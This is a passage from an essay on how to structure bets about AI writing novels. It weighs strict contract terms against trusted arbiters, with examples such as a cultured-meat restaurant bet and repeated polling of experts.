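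Ana and Ben's yearly tests should be more informative, because they measure nearly the same skill as the final test and the last one comes only a year before the deadline. But the two could still interpret the same result differently. If the AI passed with short stories in 2027, Ana might see steady progress towards novels, while Ben might have expected the pass and think the difficulty lies in the other 75,000 words. Writing down P(U if C happens) before the test would at least reveal this disagreement early.

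### Strict rules or a trusted judge

The contract is already long, and it will still miss something. *Systematizing Epistemics* describes two ways to handle this. Question writers can specify every detail at the start, or state general principles and agree on a procedure for deciding details when they matter.

Strict rules make it clear to both sides what they are betting on, but they can fail to capture what the claim meant. Suppose that in 2030 a company releases an AI whose novels millions of people buy and love, but refuses to let the testers use it. If no other system passes, Ana loses under the contract, although most people would say she was right.

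Discretion could fix this, but it gives the losing side something to dispute. Ben could fairly complain that he had bet on a controlled test, and that sales also depend on price and advertising.

Bettors who leave out the details often end up needing an arbiter. Gil describes a 2016 bet about restaurants regularly selling a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a restaurant, and the bettors needed an arbiter to define the terms more precisely and settle the dispute. Choosing an arbiter at that stage is hard because each side can guess how a candidate would rule.

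Experts can also change their minds. In a discussion under *Tricky Bets and Truth-Tracking Fields*, one commenter says physicists' opinions about black holes had shifted sharply within five years and might soon shift back. Another suggests polling a random sample of experts at several dates. If Ana and Ben's arbiters have to use the fallback, they could give their estimates twice, six months apart, and average them.

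For a friendly bet of $100, a trusted judge and one paragraph of terms are probably enough, because a long contract would take more effort than the money is worth. Bets between strangers or on public markets need stricter rules, because the people betting have less reason to accept a judge's opinion.

Ana and Ben have enough at stake to use both a count of readers' choices and arbiters. The count should decide the bet, and nobody should be able to change the pass mark. The arbiters should decide only what the contract leaves open, such as whether a book that changes in response to its reader is a novel. They should rule before the testers count the choices, so that they can't know which side a ruling will help.

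After the result, the arbiters could publish a separate opinion on whether the original claim came true. If the company with the beloved novels had refused the test, Ben would collect the money, but the arbiters could still write that Ana had been right about AI.
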